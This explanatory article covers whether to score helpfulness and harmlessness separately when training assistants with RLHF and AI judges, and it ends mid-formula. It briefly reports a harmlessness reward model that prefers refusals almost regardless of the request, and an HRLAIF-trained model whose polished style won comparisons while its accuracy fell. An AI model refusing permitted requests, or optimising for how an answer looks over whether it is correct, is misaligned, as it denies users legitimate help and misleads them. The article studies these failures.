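# Judging harmlessness and helpfulness separately when training language models

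## What does it mean to judge harmlessness and helpfulness separately?

A large language model is first trained to continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant in a later stage called post-training, much of which relies on raters comparing two answers to the same prompt and picking the better one. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though much of the feedback now comes from other models. People want an assistant to be both helpful and harmless, but the two are not always compatible. Helpfulness is how well an answer serves the person who asked. Harmlessness, or safety, is how far the answer avoids enabling or causing harm. A developer can ask for one verdict that weighs both (joint scoring), or collect a score for each without regard to the other (separate scoring) and decide afterwards how to combine them.

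When paid humans made every comparison, asking a second question about each pair of answers cost more money. Cost is mostly no longer a constraint, because models can now make the comparisons. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) puts the price of one human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and the price of one from a frontier model at under a cent. Developers can now afford to ask nearly anything about an answer, but they still have to decide what to ask.

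### From a pair of answers to a trained model

Training on preferences begins with a model that already follows instructions. For each of many prompts, the developer samples two answers from the model, and a rater marks the better one. The prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice form a preference pair, and a collection of these pairs is called preference data.

In the classic recipe the pairs train a second model, the reward model. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a whole answer. Nobody supplies the right numbers. The pairs only show which of two answers should get the higher one, and a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects scores to choices:

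$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, $e^{-1.5}$ is about 0.22, and the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 1/1.22, or about 82%. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.20 if the rater picked A and 1.70 if the rater picked B. Training goes through tens of thousands of pairs, and each update changes the reward model a little to lower the penalty.

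The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves the prediction at 82%. A reward model fitted this way therefore ranks answers without setting a threshold for which ones are acceptable. This hardly matters for helpfulness, but it matters a lot for harm, because the less harmful of two sets of bomb-making instructions is still unacceptable.

The developer then trains the policy, which is the model they want to improve. The policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because a reward model's scores are only reliable on text similar to its training data.

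There is a shortcut. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the separate reward model and train the policy on the pairs themselves. Their method replaces the score $r$ with

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

which measures how much likelier the policy $\pi$ makes answer $y$ to prompt $x$ than the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ did, scaled by a constant $\beta$. Put into the Bradley-Terry formula, this gives a penalty that falls when the policy raises the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The method needs a winner for every pair. A developer who holds two scores per answer has to settle who won before this kind of training can start, or else rewrite the penalty.

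### Prompted judges and trained ones

A judge is a model that scores or compares answers in place of a rater. The simplest judge is an ordinary language model with written instructions. Lambert reproduces a well-known example from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, in which the judge is instructed to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The list doesn't include harm, so any weight the judge gives harm has to come from its own training, and the developer never sees that weight.

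A trained reward model is also a judge. It learns its standards from labels, so changing those standards requires collecting new labels, whereas a prompted judge needs only a new sentence in its instructions. However, Lambert reports that trained reward models still tend to outperform prompted judges on the standard tests of judging.

Many pipelines use a language model's verdicts on pairs of answers to train a reward model. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each pair, it queried its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 four times, shuffling the order of the answers because judges can favour a position. It averaged the four verdicts, discarded pairs with close scores, and kept the chosen and rejected answers at comparable lengths. It then used the remaining 66,000 pairs to train a reward model for helpfulness.

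### One request, two answers

For most pairs of answers, judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness don't conflict. If someone asks for a bread recipe, the more helpful answer is preferred and harm isn't an issue. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where the judgments do conflict, in which a user asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and points out the legal risks, while the other gives a full, well-organized response. A rater would be correct to label the detailed answer as more helpful to the user and the refusal as less harmful.

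When raters are asked only which answer is better, they have to trade harmlessness against helpfulness, and the label records only the result. If seven raters in ten choose the refusal, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores differ by the natural logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85. The difference would be the same if seven in ten preferred the clearer of two bread recipes. We therefore can't tell from the score difference whether raters had a mild preference between similar answers or made a hard choice between very different ones.

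Most people would decide the serial killer case quickly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, by OpenAI researchers Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), gives a harder case, in which a user asks what battery, wiring and current are needed to ignite two grams of pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from 25 metres away. Two raters could agree exactly on how useful and how dangerous a detailed answer would be, and still give opposite joint labels because they weigh danger differently. Someone looking only at the labels could not tell this disagreement from carelessness.

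When harmlessness and helpfulness are labeled separately, somebody still has to decide how much usefulness justifies a given amount of risk. The developer makes that trade-off with a formula, which they can read and change, instead of leaving it to the rater. Leaving it to the rater has some merit, because the rater can see the particular case, while the formula uses only two scores.

How often the two labels conflict also depends on how helpfulness is defined. In the labels of Dai and colleagues, the fuller answer to the serial-killer question counts as more helpful. Yuan and colleagues use a broader definition, which credits an answer for doing what the user asked and also for serving the user's underlying well-being. A well-explained refusal that offers safe alternatives can then score well on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the labels conflict less often. But the two judgments are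 also less separate, because anyone judging helpfulness this way has to consider safety to some extent.

### Four places to split

"Separate" can describe any of four points in the pipeline:

1. The question put to the rater: "which is better?", or one question about help and another about harm.
2. The judge: the same person or model answers both questions, or a different one answers each.
3. The reward model: one model learns from all the labels, or each kind of label trains its own.
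4. The training objective: the policy chases a single number, or training treats help and harm differently, for instance by rewarding one and setting a limit on the other.

A pipeline can split at one of these points and merge at the next. The earliest well-known example did exactly that.

In April 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They had crowdworkers chat with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and choose between two responses at every turn. In one version of the task, the workers asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the more harmful response. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful. They collected about 118,000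 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons. On a sample of the data, the researchers' own choices matched the crowdworkers' only about 63% of the time, so both sets of labels were noisy.

Asking workers to pick the more harmful response had the side effect of making the red-teaming dialogues steadily worse, because each conversation continued from the response they picked. The data contained many examples of what to avoid but, after the first turn, very few examples of thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues advised others to have workers pick the better response instead.

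The questions were separate, but both sets of comparisons went into one reward model, which produced the single score used to train the policy. A reward model trained mainly on one set did worse than chance on the other, but training on a mixture worked. No pair of responses was judged on both questions. Nobody recorded which of two red-teaming responses was more helpful, for example, so the data can't be used to measure how often the two qualities conflict.

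*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), published by Anthropic in December 2022, also used different judges for the two qualities. It still used human labels for helpfulness, 135,296 of them, but took all 182,831 harmlessness labels from a language model. Each prompt to the model contained a conversation, two responses marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 written principles drawn at random. The probabilities the model gave to "A" and "B" became the label. One principle began with the question of which response was less harmful, then included an instruction to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. Politeness is not the same as harmlessness, so other qualities can affect the label even when the question is meant to be only about harm.

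The researchers then trained a single "hybrid" reward model on both kinds of label. When the judge reasoned step by step before answering, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on them gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% label corresponds to a score difference of only about 0.4, while a human label recorded as a plain win pushes the difference as high as the rest of the data allows. The format of the labels could therefore act as a weight between harmlessness and helpfulness, even though nobody chose one.

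Using different judges for the two qualities creates a second complication. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while model-made data has low noise and high bias. If a hybrid reward model turns out better on one quality than the other, the cause may be either asking about each quality separately or using different judges.

Dai and colleagues, at Peking University, kept helpfulness and harmlessness separate in both labelling and training. The same crowdworkers ranked each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so it is possible to count how often the two rankings conflict. The workers also marked each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. These labels provide the zero point that Bradley-Terry scores lack. The harm model, which they call a cost model, learns to score unsafe answers above zero and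 safe ones below, in addition to learning the usual ranking. They then train the policy to maximise the helpfulness reward while keeping the average cost under a limit.

| Pipeline | Question | Who answers | Reward model | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, April 2022 | separate | crowdworkers for both | one | one score |
| Bai and colleagues, December 2022 | separate | people for helpfulness, a model for harmlessness | one | one score |
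| Dai and colleagues | separate | the same crowdworkers for both | two | reward for help, limit on harm |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | separate | a prompted model for helpfulness, labels from safety guidelines for harm | two | one of the two scores, depending on the prompt |

The 2022 data is still in use. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), which tests whether models can imitate individual raters, samples 700 conversations from each half of it and treats helpfulness and harmlessness as separate tasks. Training with two reward models has also become common. The experiments in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) reuse a helpfulness model and a harmlessness cost model from an earlier project. The two models can differ in size. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) builds its helpfulness model on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and its safety model on an 8-billion-parameter version, with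 expert annotators labelling safety violations in answers to adversarial prompts. The two scores can still be combined at the last step. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which was used for GPT-5, multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score to get one reward.

The last row of the table shows a different kind of separation, by prompt. DeepSeek sorted its general prompts into a helpfulness set and a safety set, and an answer gets only the reward that belongs to its prompt's set. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) has a similar design, in which a moderation tool scores answers to harmful prompts and a general reward model scores answers to harmless ones. No answer is scored by both judges, so how the prompts are sorted matters a great deal. The second design groups ambiguous prompts with the harmless ones. If a question like the one about the pyrogen were sorted that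 way, its answer would get no separate safety score.

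## Are labels better when each quality is scored on its own?

Raters might answer two narrow questions more reliably than one broad one. Dai and colleagues tested this by having people label the same answers both ways, and the separate labels did better on both of the study's measures. It is harder to say how much better, because one label per pair of answers is awkward to compare with two.

### When people label both ways

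The crowdworkers ranked each pair of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, using fixed definitions. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of the 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime and animal abuse. The guidelines defined helpfulness as clarity, relevance and quality, separately from harm.

People don't find it natural to judge harmlessness and helpfulness separately. In early talks with the annotation team, the researchers learned that workers might struggle to do so. In response, they wrote two guides, one on the categories of harm and one on how the two rankings differ. They also screened about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched their answer keys at least 90% of the time.

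Dai and colleagues also asked workers for a single overall preference between answers from the first round of training, keeping the rest of the labelling process the same. Workers agreed with each other on this preference 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety.

Those gaps look small, but two workers tossing coins would already agree half the time. A simple model gives a better sense of their size. Suppose that every pair has a correct label, and that each worker finds it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two workers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

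$$\text{agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Solving for $p$ gives the last column below.

| Question | Two workers agree | Implied accuracy of one worker |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more helpful? | 69.00% | 81% |
| Which is safer? | 66.53% | 79% |
| Which is better overall? | 61.65% | 74% |

The model ignores ties and treats every pair as equally hard, so the last column is only a rough guide. It suggests a worker mislabels about one pair in four when the question is broad and about one in five when it is narrow.

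However, workers answer two narrow questions about each pair and can get either one wrong. If agreement on one ranking were independent of agreement on the other, two workers would agree on both only 46% of the time (0.69 × 0.6653). That is better than the 25% that coin tossing would give, but well below 61.65%. The true figure could be anywhere between 36% and 67%, depending on whether workers disagree about the same pairs in both rankings.

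The relevant agreement rate depends on the rule for combining the two labels. Suppose the developer picks the safe answer when only one of the two is safe, and otherwise picks the more helpful one. When both answers are safe, only the helpfulness ranking counts, so the workers' agreement on the winner is their agreement on helpfulness. If the rule instead adds the two scores, a mistake in either ranking can change the winner. The 61.65% should be compared with how often two workers would agree on the winner once the rule has combined each worker's labels, which neither 46% nor 69% measures.

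A developer could instead use the extra labour to have three workers each give an overall preference and take the majority. Under the same model, the majority would be correct about 83% of the time, slightly more often than one worker answering a narrow question. But these labels would not record why an answer won, so a developer who later wanted to give harm more weight would have to collect new ones.

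Workers can also agree often and still produce bad labels. They would agree almost perfectly on which of two answers is longer, but that wouldn't make length a good measure of harm. If they all used the same shortcut to judge harm, such as ranking any refusal as safer, they would agree more often, but their labels would be worse.

The second measure is closer to a test of correctness. The researchers inspected at least 10% of each batch and recorded how often they agreed with the workers. Average agreement was at least 90% for the separate labels and below 80% for the overall preference. But the researchers also used 90% as the threshold for accepting a batch, so the average across accepted batches was unlikely to be lower.

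The 90% figure is also hard to reconcile with how often workers agreed with each other. If two workers each match the researchers on 90% of pairs, they should agree with each other on at least 80%, since each differs from the researchers on only 10%. The workers actually agreed 69% and 67% of the time. The data firm's quality team reviewed every batch before the researchers saw it, which may explain part of the difference. An inspector may also approve a finished label that they would not have chosen themselves.

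Even so, a fall of more than ten points under the same kind of inspection is worth taking seriously. Workers who gave an overall preference could fail the inspection by weighing help against harm differently from the researchers, so carelessness need not be the cause.

Dai and colleagues also trained a model on the overall labels. It became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under their full method. The full method also has two reward models and a different training objective, so the difference may not come from the labels.

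### One call or several

With a model as the judge, agreement between raters matters less, because one judge can label every pair. The labels still have to match what careful people would choose. The developer also has more ways to ask for labels: one overall verdict, both scores in a single call to the model, or a separate call for each score. A single call for both scores takes less compute than separate calls, because the judge reads the prompt and the answers only once, but the scores may influence each other.

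Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared judging one criterion per call with judging all of a text's criteria in a single call that returned a verdict on each. They used three fast, lower-priced models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each model judged 1,021 human-labeled texts from nine sets, which included chatbot replies, student essays and chemistry answers. Judging one criterion per call took a total of 5,003 calls. The wording of the criteria and the order of the options were the same in both runs.

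Only four of the 27 comparisons (three judges on nine sets) show a clear difference in accuracy. Compared with separate calls, a shared call raised accuracy by about six points for both Luna and Gemini on essays by learners of English. It lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on long answers to Reddit questions, and Gemini's by 4.5 points on HelpSteer2, a set of assistant replies. Of the remaining comparisons, 16 showed nearly equal accuracy and seven were inconclusive.

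The gains on essays matter less for preference data than they seem to. All three judges marked the essays much more harshly than people had, and Luna matched the human level only 14.1% of the time. With a shared call, Luna's average mark rose from 1.28 levels below the human mark to 1.05 below. More marks then match the human ones, but a preference pair needs only the ranking, and a judge that is equally harsh on every answer still ranks them correctly. On one trait, cohesion, Luna's accuracy fell from 44.6% to 32.6%.

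Another problem with using human labels as the standard is that raters may not judge each quality on its own. In HelpSteer2, people's scores for correctness and overall helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94. This could be because the replies really were good or bad on both counts together, or because the raters didn't score the two separately. If they didn't, a judge that separates the criteria properly would look less accurate than one that mixes them up the way the raters did.

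Scoring each criterion in a separate call took 4.9 times as many requests, but cost only 1.82 times as much for Luna, 1.79 times for Gemini and 1.23 times for DeepSeek. Most of the cost comes from the text the judge writes, and it writes reasoning and an explanation for each criterion whether the calls are separate or combined.

None of the nine sets pairs a helpfulness score with a harmlessness score. The closest match, at least in the number of questions, is HealthBench, a set of chatbot replies about health with an average of two criteria per reply. Separate calls on HealthBench cost about a third more with Luna and Gemini. They had no measurable benefit, as accuracy changed by half a point or less for every judge. Separate calls could still have an effect specific to helpfulness and harmlessness.

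### Does one impression colour the other scores?

The usual argument for scoring each quality in a separate call is the halo effect, in which a rater's impression of one quality influences the scores for others. For example, a fluent, courteous answer to a dangerous question might seem safer than it is. If that happens often, the harmlessness score partly repeats the helpfulness score, and the developer gets less information than two independent scores would provide.

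Halo is difficult to measure because good work is often good in several ways. An essay with strong arguments may also have good grammar, so a judge that scores both highly may be right. To account for this, Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, first fitted a statistical model that predicts each sub-score from the quality of the essay, the harshness of the judge and the difficulty of the criterion. The model's errors show where a judge scored higher or lower than predicted. If a judge that scores an essay's grammar higher than predicted also tends to score its argument higher than predicted, the errors are correlated. Sunkavalli measures halo as the average of these correlations.

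Twelve judges scored 977 Brazilian exam essays on five criteria, giving all five scores in one call. Their halo averaged 0.26, ranging from 0.15 for two versions of Claude Sonnet to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Sunkavalli then had the six cheaper judges score each criterion in a separate call. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved.

This test was not part of the study's registered plan, and a lower correlation does not necessarily mean the scores are better. Each separate call adds its own random error, and unrelated errors lower correlations without making any score more accurate, which could explain some of the drop.

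It is also unclear whether models show more halo than people. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that the judges showed at least as much halo as trained human raters, but the judges and the people had scored different essays in different languages. When both scored the same two sets of English essays, the result reversed. The judges' median halo was 0.19 on one set and 0.37 on the other, while the human raters' halo was 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. The same people's halo had been between 0.00 and 0.26 when the statistical model included only human raters. Sunkavalli leaves the question open because the measure depends so heavily on which raters are included.

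In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), Haldar, Cho and colleagues used 1,600 news summaries that people had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Crowdworkers had rated the four qualities almost interchangeably, whereas experts had distinguished between them. The researchers examined which group a model judge resembles internally.

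The researchers had the judge score each criterion in a separate call and recorded its internal state just before each score. They used a sparse autoencoder to break that state down into thousands of possible features, only a few of which are active at once. For each criterion, they picked out the features that were active disproportionately often on summaries that experts had rated highly, or on ones they had rated poorly. If a judge represented only general quality, roughly the same features would turn up for every criterion.

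Some difference between the features selected for two criteria would appear by chance, so Haldar and colleagues split the summaries in half and repeated the selection on each half. When the criterion was the same, the two halves shared 86% of the smaller set's features in Google's Gemma 3 and 83% in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. When the criteria differed, they shared 62% in Gemma and 40% in Qwen. The question in the prompt therefore affected which features tracked quality much more than chance did. The judges' scores also separated the criteria more like the experts' scores than like the crowdworkers', although neither judge's scores grouped the four qualities the way the experts' did.

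This is consistent with the evidence of halo, because Sunkavalli found halo mainly in scores from a shared call, and Haldar and colleagues never used one. We would expect both results if a model can tell qualities apart but does so less well when it scores them together.

However, asking about one quality at a time did not always produce good answers. On fluency, both judges agreed with the experts less often than chance, with scores of −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Simple classifiers that Haldar and colleagues trained on the judges' internal features reached 0.56 and 0.60, so those features did contain information about fluency. The instructions may partly explain the judges' poor agreement with the experts, because they called for text without formatting problems and every summary in the set was in lower case.

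When each quality is scored separately, the labels depend more on how each question is worded. A badly phrased line about fluency can make the whole fluency label unreliable, whereas in a joint verdict it would be one consideration among several. The same would apply to a harmlessness question that also mentions politeness, as one of the principles in *Constitutional AI* does.

### Judges that give the same answer to every question

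A judge that labels preference data must be able to pick different winners on different criteria when the answers warrant it. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models for this ability in *Multi-Crit*, using prompts that contain an image. Nine PhD students compared pairs of answers on one criterion at a time, such as completeness, clarity or freedom from invented details. The researchers discarded pairs on which three strong judge models had agreed about overall quality, and mostly kept pairs where the students preferred different answers on different criteria. They then gave each model one criterion per call and told it to ignore everything else.

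On open-ended tasks, the best judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, matched the human verdict on 69.67% of individual criteria but got every criterion right on only 32.78% of prompts. The second figure is lower mostly because the prompts had an average of 3.3 criteria. A judge that is right 70% of the time, with unrelated errors, would get them all right about 30% of the time. Anyone who collects several labels per pair will likewise get all of them right less often than any one of them, whether the labels come from people or models.

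A more useful measure is the share of prompts with conflicting human verdicts on which the judge also picked different winners for at least one of the conflicting pairs of criteria. o4-mini scored 64.56%. A judge that tossed a coin for each of three criteria would pick the same winner for all three only a quarter of the time, so it would score 75%. So o4-mini tended to favour one answer across criteria, even with separate calls and explicit instructions. The tendency seems to depend on the task, since o4-mini scored 83.49% on prompts where it compared chains of reasoning.

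Some judges usually chose the same answer whatever the criterion. UnifiedReward-7B, a model fine-tuned as a judge, picked different winners for different criteria on only 16.50% of the conflicting open-ended prompts. The general-purpose model it was fine-tuned from, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, did so on 36.14%.

Xiong and colleagues point out that developers usually fine-tune such judges on single overall preferences. That may teach a model to give its overall verdict whichever quality it is asked to judge. This doesn't always happen, since R1-Reward, another judge built on the same Qwen model, improved to 45.63%. Still, developers who prompt a reward model trained on overall preferences to judge harmlessness alone should first check that its answers differ from its overall verdicts.

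A developer can easily check whether the judge separates the two qualities by giving it pairs where help and harm clearly conflict, such as a full answer and a refusal to the same dangerous request, and asking which response is more helpful and which is less harmful. If the judge picks the same winner for both questions, a second call uses more compute without adding information.

The models in *Multi-Crit* are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The test also has no criterion for harm. A refusal of a dangerous request is much easier to notice than a slight gain in clarity or completeness, so judges may find help and harm easier to separate than the qualities Xiong and colleagues chose. Borderline requests, where both answers give some information, would be a harder test.

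### From labels to a trained model

Better labels are only useful if they produce a better model. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at Tencent reported an early experiment with AI-labelled data in *HRLAIF*. They began with overall verdicts, having GPT-3.5 compare each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped. They then trained a reward model and then a 13-billion-parameter policy on the results.

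Human evaluators preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, with a win ratio of 58.13%. Yet the share of answers they found satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and useful all at once, fell from 62.92% to 58.33%. The trained model wrote longer, more detailed and better-presented answers, which won comparisons, but it also made more mistakes. The overall preference reflected the improvement in style but not the loss of accuracy.

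GPT-3.5's preferences matched human ones 48.13% of the time on multiple-choice questions and 55.55% on maths problems, which is hardly better than guessing. For maths and multiple choice, Li and colleagues therefore had the judge first check each final answer against the known solution, then compare the reasoning behind the correct ones. Agreement with people rose to 82.21% and 80.0%.

For harm, they sent about 14,000 prompts from a safety dataset to the model they were about to train, and used GPT-4 to find the harmful responses. The model then rewrote these to be harmless. This produced about 1,000 pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless response.

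| Labels used in training | Average on helpfulness benchmarks | Toxic answers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall comparison only | 47.05 | 0.61% |
| With answer checking | 47.80 | 0.61% |
| With answer checking and harm pairs | 47.51 | 0.31% |

Answer checking raised helpfulness slightly and left toxicity unchanged. The harm pairs then halved toxicity, from 0.61% to 0.31%, and lowered helpfulness by 0.29 points. All of these differences are small. The toxicity test has about 6,500 prompts, so the number of toxic answers fell from around 40 to around 20. Li and colleagues also took the best helpfulness score and the best toxicity score from each training run separately. These may come from different points in the run, so no single model necessarily achieved both scores.

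The table is also weak evidence for separate scoring. Label accuracy improved because the judge had the correct solutions, but there is no answer key for harmlessness. The harm pairs were new training examples rather than new labels on old ones, so the extra data may have lowered toxicity regardless of the wording of the judge's question. Each version still had only one reward model. The experiment supports the more modest claim that labels aimed at a specific weakness can change what the model learns about it.

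None of these studies isolates the choice a developer faces, which is whether to ask the judge for one overall verdict or for separate scores for help and harm. An experiment that did so would keep the answers, the judge model and the training method the same for both options. It would also match the number of calls by comparing the two separate scores with the average of two overall verdicts, because repetition alone reduces random error. A third version, in which the judge gives both scores in one call, would show whether any benefit comes from asking two questions or from asking them in separate calls.

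The choice of pairs would matter just as much. When one answer is both more helpful and less harmful, any sensible rule for combining the scores picks the same winner as a competent overall verdict, so separate and overall scoring can differ only through mistakes. Most pairs from a random sample of everyday prompts would be of this kind, so the sample could show no difference even if separate scoring worked much better on the rest. The experiment would need many requests like the one about igniting pyrogen from a distance, and expert ratings of how useful and how dangerous each answer is.

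## Does one reward model learn both goals as well as two?

A developer with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness can train one reward model for each quality, or a single reward model on both sets of labels. Two models need more memory and compute, because both have to score every answer the policy writes. Experiments so far suggest that small reward models lose accuracy when they learn both goals together, and that larger ones lose much less.

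### What a single score can represent

Whether one score can capture both qualities depends on how the developer collected the labels. In Anthropic's 2022 data, each pair of answers has only one label, for either helpfulness or harmlessness. A single reward model can in principle fit all of these labels by giving high scores to full answers to ordinary requests and to refusals of dangerous ones, because it receives the prompt as well as the answer.

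In the data from Dai and colleagues, each pair has both labels, which sometimes conflict, as they do for the question about becoming a serial killer. Let $d$ be the score of the detailed answer to that question minus the score of the refusal. A single Bradley-Terry model trained on both labels pays a total penalty of

$$\log(1 + e^{-d}) + \log(1 + e^{d})$$

which is lowest at $d = 0$. The best the model can do is give both answers the same score, even though neither label was in doubt. It would treat two equally good bread recipes the same way. Labels like these need two outputs, which can come from two models or from one model that produces two numbers.

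The main experiments on joint training use Anthropic's data. They test whether one score can reflect different standards for different requests, which is easier than fitting opposite labels on the same pair of responses.

### Mixing the two kinds of label

In the April 2022 experiments, Bai and colleagues varied the share of harmlessness comparisons from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They kept the total at about 42,000 comparisons and repeated the test on models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

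A reward model that had learned nothing relevant would score about 50%. The models trained on only one kind of comparison did far worse than that on the other kind, so they must have learned a preference that is usually wrong there. A preference for answers that engage with the request would have this effect, because it is usually right for requests for help with an essay but usually wrong for requests for help with a bank robbery.

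Larger models trained on a mixture were less sensitive to the proportions of the two kinds of data. Bai and colleagues also tried multiplying the penalty for mistakes on harmlessness comparisons. Raising the multiplier from 1 to 10 reduced the smallest model's accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4%, but the largest model's by only 1.5%. They suggest that a mixed reward model may first classify the request and then score the response accordingly, and that larger models may be better at distinguishing reasonable requests from harmful ones.

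The conflict seems to be specific to these two goals. When the researchers added comparisons of summaries to the mixture, large models did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone. Models trained only on helpfulness were very well calibrated, meaning that their predicted probabilities closely matched raters' actual choices, while models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident.

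Meta trained two reward models for its Llama 2 chat models, partly because of this tension. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, reported how often each one picked the answer that Meta's raters had preferred:

| Reward model | Safety test | Helpfulness test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 64.5% | 56.2% |
| Helpfulness | 62.8% | 63.2% |

The safety model was only 1.7 points better than the helpfulness model on safety, and seven points worse on helpfulness. But neither model was trained on only one kind of label, so the table compares two mixtures with different proportions. About a tenth of the safety model's data was about helpfulness. The helpfulness model's data combined all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons with a similar amount drawn from its safety comparisons and from public datasets.

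Of the two models, the helpfulness model is closer to a joint model. Using it alone would have lost Meta 1.7 points on the safety test, not counting any effect of the rule that gave the safety score priority in risky cases. Touvron and colleagues argued that a single model would have a harder task, because it would have to tell adversarial prompts from safe ones as well as pick the better answer. They did not report results for a single model trained on all the data, so the argument remained untested.

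### Fifty-four small reward models

The most direct comparison came in June 2026, in Tanwar and Atanasova's *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained each of six base models (three sizes each of SmolLM2 and GPT-2) in three separate ways: on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, on its harmlessness comparisons, and on both together. Repeating every run with three random seeds gave 54 reward models. The mixed models were trained on all the comparisons used for the single-goal models, so a shortage of examples can't explain their results. It could have in the 2022 experiments, where the total number of comparisons was fixed, so a mixture contained fewer of each kind.

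The table shows each model's accuracy on held-out comparisons of the kind it was trained on. The last column is the two specialists' average accuracy minus the mixed model's accuracy.

| Base model | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Mixed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% | 6.1 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% | 4.0 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% | 1.0 |
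| GPT-2 small | 69.2% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3% | 72.0% | 68.2% | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1% | 72.1% | 64.7% | 5.9 |

Every mixed model did worse than its specialists. Among the SmolLM2 models, the shortfall shrank from six points to one as the models grew, which fits the pattern from 2022. The GPT-2 models did not follow this pattern, although the mixed runs of GPT-2 large varied much more between seeds than the others. The largest model in the study has 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the six-point losses are probably weak evidence about the reward models that leading developers train.

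Two specialists also have twice as many parameters as one mixed model of the same size. But at the smallest scale, two specialists with 135 million parameters each scored about 70% on their own comparisons, while a mixed model with 360 million parameters scored 68.5%.

However, the specialists had an advantage unrelated to size. Each one was given only its own kind of comparison, so it didn't need to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A developer who deploys two specialists must choose which one to use for each prompt, for example by sorting the prompts beforehand, as DeepSeek did. Sorting mistakes would reduce the specialists' lead.

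To test how much of the shortfall comes from difficulty in recognising the kind of request, researchers could tag every prompt with the set it came from and retrain the mixed model. If the shortfall disappeared, that difficulty would have been the cause. If it remained, the more likely cause would be learning two standards at once.

### Does the mixed model forget what the specialists know?

Tanwar and Atanasova also tested the models on 25 tasks from three public benchmarks, 17 about helpfulness and eight about harmlessness. They conclude that mixed models frequently underperform specialists, but this is hard to see on the helpfulness tasks. The mixed models averaged 50.3% on those tasks and the helpfulness specialists 51.3%, and the two were within three points of each other on 13 of the 17. The mixed models' two largest deficits were about seven and six points, on tasks with only 28 and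 40 pairs, so each amounts to two or three pairs. On one maths task, the mixed models did seven points better than the specialists.

The losses on harmlessness were larger. The mixed models averaged 60.6%, compared with 70.8% for the harmlessness specialists. On one set of dangerous requests, the mixed models preferred the refusal 41.6% of the time, compared with 95.8% for the specialists. Size mattered here too. The mixed SmolLM2 models scored 15%, 36% and 69% on this set, from smallest to largest.

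But the harmlessness specialist preferred refusals almost regardless of the request, which raised its score wherever refusing was correct. XSTest tests for this with both dangerous requests and safe ones that merely sound dangerous. Only the mixed models had learned to tell the two kinds apart, scoring 75% averaged over the two halves, compared with 52% for the harmlessness specialists and 51% for the helpfulness specialists.

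To measure how much the mixed model keeps of what the specialists know, Tanwar and Atanasova define a score called retention:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{|C_{\text{mixed}} \cap (C_{\text{help}} \cup C_{\text{harm}})|}{|C_{\text{help}} \cup C_{\text{harm}}|}$$

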